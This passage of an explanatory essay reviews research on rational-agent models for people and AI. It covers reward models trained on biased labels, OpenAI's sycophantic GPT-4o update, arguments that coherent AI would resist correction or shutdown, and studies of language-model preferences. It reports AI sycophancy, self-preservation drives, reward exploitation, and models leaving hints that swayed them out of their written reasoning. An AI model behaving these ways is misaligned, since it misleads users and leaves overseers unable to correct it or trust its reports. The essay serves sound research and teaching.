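Horter and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of questions designed to bring out biases. The smaller one, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem. The larger one, CogBias, has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 types of bias, of which they used 29. They reduced every question to one unbiased answer and one biased answer.

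No human annotators took part. Instead, the researchers simulated them by including each question four times, with the biased answer preferred three times and the unbiased answer once. They fitted a reward model to these labels, used it to train a small language model called Mistral-7B, and measured how often the trained model gave the unbiased answer. They also varied the ratio of labels. For CogBias, the results were:

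| Biased to unbiased labels | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with β fixed at 1 nearly eliminated unbiased answers, even though a quarter of the labels favoured them. This is because the training maximises a score rather than reproducing the proportions in the data, so if the biased answer scores higher, the best policy is to give it nearly every time.

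The results for BRU pointed the same way. With the judge's help, the model answered correctly 49.2% of the time, compared with about 10% at a fixed β. It also did 8.3 percentage points better than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions, this could easily be due to chance. Training on CogBias caused no significant loss on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

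### Why the judge decides the outcome

We can work out when the adjustment will reverse a preference. Take one question with three biased labels and one unbiased label, and let d again be the biased answer's reward minus the unbiased answer's. Write β_b for the β of the biased choices and β_u for that of the unbiased choice. The reward model minimises

−3 ln logistic(β_b d) − ln logistic(−β_u d).

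When d is 0, the slope of this expression is

(β_u − 3β_b)/2.

The curve has a single lowest point. If the slope at 0 is positive, that point lies below 0 and the unbiased answer gets the higher reward. This happens only if β_b is less than a third of β_u. With five biased labels for every unbiased one, β_b would have to be less than a fifth of β_u.

This condition explains why the other methods that Horter and colleagues tried made no difference. They fixed β at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and also drew it at random for each question, but neither method systematically gave biased choices a lower β than unbiased ones. In another test on BRU, the judge rated only whether a question was likely to provoke bias, without considering which answer the annotator had chosen. Both answers to a question then had the same β, and the trained model answered correctly 9.4% of the time, about the same as with no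 adjustment. When the judge rated only the chosen answers, the model answered correctly 54.6% of the time.

The judge doesn't have to be very confident for the preference to reverse. With k at 30, scores of 0.36 for the unbiased answer and 0.44 for the biased one give β values of 0.77 and 0.23, which is enough to reverse it. But scores of 0.20 and 0.30 give β values of 0.998 and 0.95, so the biased answer keeps the higher reward even though the judge ranked the answers correctly.

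The judge needs to be right most of the time. Suppose it always gives one answer a β near 1 and the other a β near 0, and is right on a fraction a of the questions involving a certain bias. If the reward model treats these questions alike, the unbiased answers have a total weight of a and the biased answers 3(1 − a), so the preference reverses only if a is above 75%.

The results for individual biases roughly fit this calculation. The judge was over 85% accurate on 21 types of bias, and on all of these the trained model gave the unbiased answer at least 80 percentage points more often than with a fixed β. On the four types where the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one percentage point. The judge was less than 80% accurate on every type that showed almost no improvement.

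Horter and colleagues say the method is fairly insensitive to the judge's errors. They added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and found that the adjustments to β still did more good than harm on average. However, they only recalculated β and did not retrain the language model. At 57% accuracy, the ratio of good to harm was only 1.12, far too low for one unbiased label to outweigh three biased ones.

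The judge also needed some help from people who knew which answers were biased. CogBias used only 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for those types.

Anyone can check the answer to the Linda problem with a proof. The sunk cost fallacy, also among the biases in BRU, is less clear. Bob drove through a snowstorm because he had paid for his ticket. An observer might call this a mistake or think he was protecting his self-respect. A judge asked about the Allais choices would have to side with either Savage or Allais. Its verdict is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the reward model will then encode one side's view as what people want.

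Horter and colleagues recognise this risk of paternalism, but say they discount people's choices only where decades of psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defence is reasonable for errors of logic and probability, but weaker where people stand by their choices after hearing the arguments, as many participants in the Osnabrück experiment did.

### Approval and clicks

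People other than annotators also train AI systems through their choices. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to seek approval sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate answers instead of improving the answers.

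Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of the company's testers had found the model slightly "off", but that the company released the update because it did well in A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions of a product.

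The Linda problem arises on a much larger scale when a reward model is fitted to users' thumbs-up clicks. If a flattering reply gets a thumbs-up more often than an honest one, the model will score flattery higher. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, but more clicks would only have reduced the model's uncertainty about that ranking. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called including thumbs-up data risky and doubted that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

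OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is a company's account of its own mistake rather than an experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks. The episode is also weaker evidence about individuals than it might seem, because the users who complained may not have been the ones who clicked thumbs-up, and some people may enjoy flattery and see nothing wrong with it. To show that people approve of replies they would reject on reflection, researchers would have to ask the same users when they read the reply and again later.

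Websites that use people's past behaviour to choose what to show them face a similar difficulty. Evans and colleagues mention social networks as one use for algorithms that infer preferences, and their donut example applies directly. Suppose a woman opens an infuriating post two times out of three when it appears next to an article she would value more. A system that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will infer that she prefers the infuriating posts and show her more of them. The site could ask her the next day which she was glad to have read, but its designers would then have to decide how much weight to give her answer relative to her clicks, and more click data can't determine that weight.

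## Do AI systems themselves fit the idealised agent model?

Some AI researchers also use the idealised model to predict what AI systems will do. They argue that a capable AI will come to resemble a VNM-rational agent even if nobody programs a utility function into it, because incoherent agents waste resources, and either the system or its developers will tend to correct the waste.

### The argument from wasted resources

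The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A money pump can exploit an agent with circular preferences, so a system able to rewrite its own code would have a reason to remove them. Omohundro expected such systems to settle on explicit utility functions and then protect them, since a system whose goals were changed would do less to achieve its original ones. People in AI safety worry about the second step because a system that maximises a fixed utility function may have a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct it or switch it off.

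Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2017) that incoherence wastes resources even when nobody sets out to exploit it. In one of his examples, a hospital pays $2 million for a treatment that will save one life but refuses to pay $500,000 for equipment that would save another. With enough opportunities of the second kind, it could have saved four people for the same money. To avoid such waste, it has to apply about the same price per life to all its decisions, which means choosing as if it had a consistent utility function.

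### Coherence without goals

Rohin Shah replied in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018) with the example of a robot that only twitches. If outcomes are complete histories, the robot is VNM-rational because some utility function favours exactly those twitches. Yet it will never gather money or resist being switched off. Similarly, an agent that pays to go round a circle of trades is wasting money only if we assume that it values the money and not the trades.

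Defenders of the model can reply that developers train AI systems to produce future results, such as working software or a profit, and have no use for a robot that only twitches. Steven Byrnes argues this in a comment on an online essay, *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*. He suggests asking how much a system cares about the future rather than how closely it fits the axioms. Other things equal, an AI that cares only about the distant future will have more effect on it than one that also cares about leaving humans in control. But Byrnes doubts that a mind's concern for the future must displace its other values as it gets smarter, because an agent that cares about following a norm has no reason to plan a change that would make it stop caring.

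This is a better argument for expecting goal-directed AI than the theorem alone, but it relies on claims about training and competition that do not follow from any theorem about preferences.

### Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid losses?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection to the argument in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). The VNM theorem describes agents who satisfy its axioms, but it does not establish that agents who violate them must be worse off. Thornley argues that agents with incomplete preferences need not lose anything.

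Suppose the woman with job offers in Leeds and Lisbon has no view on how they compare, and would still have none if the Leeds salary were £1,000 lower. She might swap the Leeds offer for Lisbon, then swap Lisbon for Leeds at the lower salary. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up £1,000 worse off. Thornley's solution is never to choose an option that is worse than one already turned down. She can still swap Leeds for Lisbon, but she can't then accept the lower Leeds salary, so she avoids the loss without having to rank the two offers.

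Her choice now depends on what she turned down earlier, which Gustafsson's premise of decision-tree separability forbids. But the original argument was supposed to rest on wasted resources, not on a premise about what rational agents may consider. An AI system could also keep track of its refused options more easily than a person could.

John Wentworth and David Lorell made a more practical objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member has a veto. Suppose an AI that runs a factory values both output and safety but has no exchange rate between them, so it accepts a change only if neither gets worse. Half the time it is offered a change that raises output by 10 and lowers safety by 1, and half the time one that raises safety by 10 and lowers output by 1. It refuses both, but if it had committed in advance to accepting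 both, its expected gain would have been 4.5 on each measure. The commitment is an improvement by the AI's own standards, and after making it, the AI behaves as if it had a fixed exchange rate.

So incompleteness can leave an agent worse off than it could be, but only if the agent foresees both kinds of offer and can commit itself in advance. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed building AI systems that have no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown, so that they would not spend resources influencing when it happens. Commitments of the kind Wentworth and Lorell describe could undo that design.

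### Are people a counterexample or a stage?

People run governments and have landed on the Moon without being VNM-rational. Some take this as a counterexample to the idea that capable minds become coherent. Others see people as an intermediate stage, and expect an agent that thinks faster and can edit itself to become more coherent than people are.

The human evidence gives each reading some support. After repeated losses, people mostly stopped reversing their preferences between choosing and pricing, but the arguments in the Osnabrück experiment did not make people follow the sure-thing principle more often overall. Everyday life seems to put little pressure on people to be coherent, since Arkes and colleagues found no recorded case of a human money pump. The pressure could be greater on an AI system that makes millions of decisions, some of them against opponents looking for flaws.

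*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* raises a third possibility. People and language models may sometimes act like expected utility maximisers because they have learned that rational agents behave this way. If so, predicting that they will act like this could be partly self-fulfilling, and other models of a mind might be just as stable. The essay tentatively offers an economy as an example. People who fear a flood spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence over everything else if no flood comes. Adding a small chance of a flood therefore changes the economy's overall preferences for the case where no flood comes. This violates the independence axiom, but economies still become more capable over time.

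### Fitting utility functions to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked the models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times and in both orders.

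They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² its variance, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Like Dora, such an agent has a stable ranking and makes random errors.

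The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if choices were random. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

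In their most widely discussed result, the researchers calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The choices behind this figure may have been less extreme than it sounds. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving N lives is a·ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. If a is 0.2 for both countries and every variance is 0.5, a model that picks the Japanese lives 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal would have an exchange rate of ten to one.

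### How much depends on the way researchers ask?

A low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of coherence when most of the comparisons are easy. Almost anyone would rank a fall in global poverty above a kayak, and a kayak above an asteroid strike. Tversky found cycles in people by offering them gambles that were hard to tell apart. Mazeika and colleagues did not give their questions to people, so their results can't show whether language models are more coherent than people. There is some evidence on this from budget choices. According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Yiting Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT's choices were more coherent than those of human subjects.

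The order of the options is a bigger problem. Even leading models sometimes choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as expressing indifference and count it as a 50–50 preference. In support, they report that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. The stocking shoppers may have broken a tie in a similar way. But a model might also choose "A" because it has no view on how the outcomes compare. One could test this by making one outcome slightly better. An indifferent agent should then choose that outcome in either order, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences might keep choosing "A".

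Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the results. They translated the questions, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed. This answers the simplest form of the objection that the preferences depend on the prompt, although the models still had to pick one of two options.

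Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, relaxed that requirement for 24 models. They asked the models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more, then had them choose an action in dilemmas where such values conflicted. When models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" about the abstract values, they did so at least 48% of the time, and some always did. Without these answers, the rest better predicted the models' forced choices in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to zero or below for many of them, because too few definite choices remained to give a reliable ranking.

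We can't yet conclude that all these models have incomplete preferences. "Depends" is a sensible answer when a model is asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, because neither is a fully described outcome. But a researcher who forbids that answer can't use the results as evidence that the models' preferences are complete.

A single utility function should also fit numerical answers. A person who would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, for example, should pay $7 to exchange the pen for the mug. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to make such estimates on a person's behalf, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so this result doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but it is a problem for developers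 who want a language model to work out what a user wants and act on it.

### Making models do what they choose

Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences, since the models never received the outcomes they chose. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' general principles with their choices in concrete scenarios, and called those choices revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that these scenarios were also hypothetical. In their own experiments, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose.

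The models could choose which of two questions to answer, which of two professional tasks to start, or whether to do a short or a long version of the same task. They chose the short version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimate that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. However, the models themselves judged which answers would be unwelcome, and they often disagreed about how to label the questions.

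More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate. Some of this came from weaker models that strongly favoured whichever option was listed first, or whichever was listed second. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, excluding such models left no clear relationship. The researchers prefer the results for all 20 models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is right if we want to know how closely a model fits the axioms. But if more capable models have fewer cycles only because they have stopped favouring one position, the trend is weak evidence that they are developing more orderly values.

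In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain results. The preferences they inferred from these choices described the models' later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as only moderate internal coherence.

### Do the preferences motivate anything?

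A VNM-rational agent that prefers one outcome to another should be willing to work for it, if the work takes little effort and makes the outcome more likely. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do this. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

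The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the entries without knowing which prize was on offer. The researchers also varied other parts of the instructions:

| First version | Second version | How often judges preferred work from the first version |
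|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize | Low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Strong plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they could evidently do better. Their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the consequences also affected it. But the models' own ranking of the prizes made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of goals that guide behaviour elsewhere.

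This evidence calls for caution because even the low-ranked prizes saved lives in three of the four groups, so a model might have tried equally hard for all of them. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. Even so, the argument about capable AI needs this kind of evidence, because a consistent ranking poses little danger if the system never acts on it.

### Do models admit what influenced them?

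Many recent language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. If this reasoning faithfully described how the model reached its answer, people could read it to learn the model's motives. Researchers test whether it is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches from A to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the remark.

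*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation is not a sign of honesty. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned rewards. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

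Young repeated the test on 12 publicly downloadable models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed about 29% of the answers. Depending on the model, 40% to 90% of these changed answers came with an acknowledgement of the hint, and a model's developer and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (36%) and to the user's opinion (54%). But these figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young classified the same answers using three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 13 percentage points.

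Models also produce unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and change their argument to defend it. Written reasoning may still help catch bad behaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that it can be highly informative even when it is incomplete.

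### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Hint tests measure only whether a model mentions an influence without being asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can report influences when asked, using a method close to the one Morris and colleagues had used on people choosing homes. (Adam Morris worked on both studies.) They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between flats according to five random weights on features such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 choices by each agent but not the weights.

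The researchers used new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how much each feature mattered. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50. Versions of the models without this training gave answers almost unrelated to the weights, so general knowledge about what people like in a flat can't explain the result. After further training on correct reports about some agents, the correlations for other agents rose to about 0.75. Reports also improved for 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models.

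The best human figure, from Morris and colleagues, was about 0.80 or slightly higher, but it averages separate correlations for each person, so it is not strictly comparable with the models' figure. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose high ceilings may also train it to say that it likes them, without any introspection.

### Is this confabulation?

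Language models learn from human explanations, so they might also explain their choices with common theories, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. They also leave out the same kinds of influence that people do. A model asked to assess a flat reports fairly accurately how much weight it gave each feature, but it often fails to mention that it deferred to the user, much as the shoppers failed to mention the position of the stockings.

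The analogy is weaker on sincerity. A person who confabulates believes her explanation, but these tests can't show whether a model believes anything about its reasons. Some omissions also look more like selective reporting than confabulation. Using a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Unlike the split-brain patient P.S., who lacked the information he left out, these models had already written about the hint. Young infers that they suppress it, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the omission needn't have a purpose.

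Another difference is that the stocking shoppers explained their choices after making them, while a model writes its reasoning before its answer, and the reasoning can help produce the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. Where these edits change the answer, the written reasoning is part of the process it describes, even if it leaves out other influences.

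Researchers can also check a model's account in ways that are impossible with a person. They can ask a model the same question with and without a hint, and it will have no memory of the first attempt, whereas a shopper asked to choose stockings again would remember her first choice. Developers can then train models to give better reports. But Plunkett and colleagues warn against training the written reasoning directly, because a model might learn to produce reasoning that looks acceptable and conceals what it is doing.
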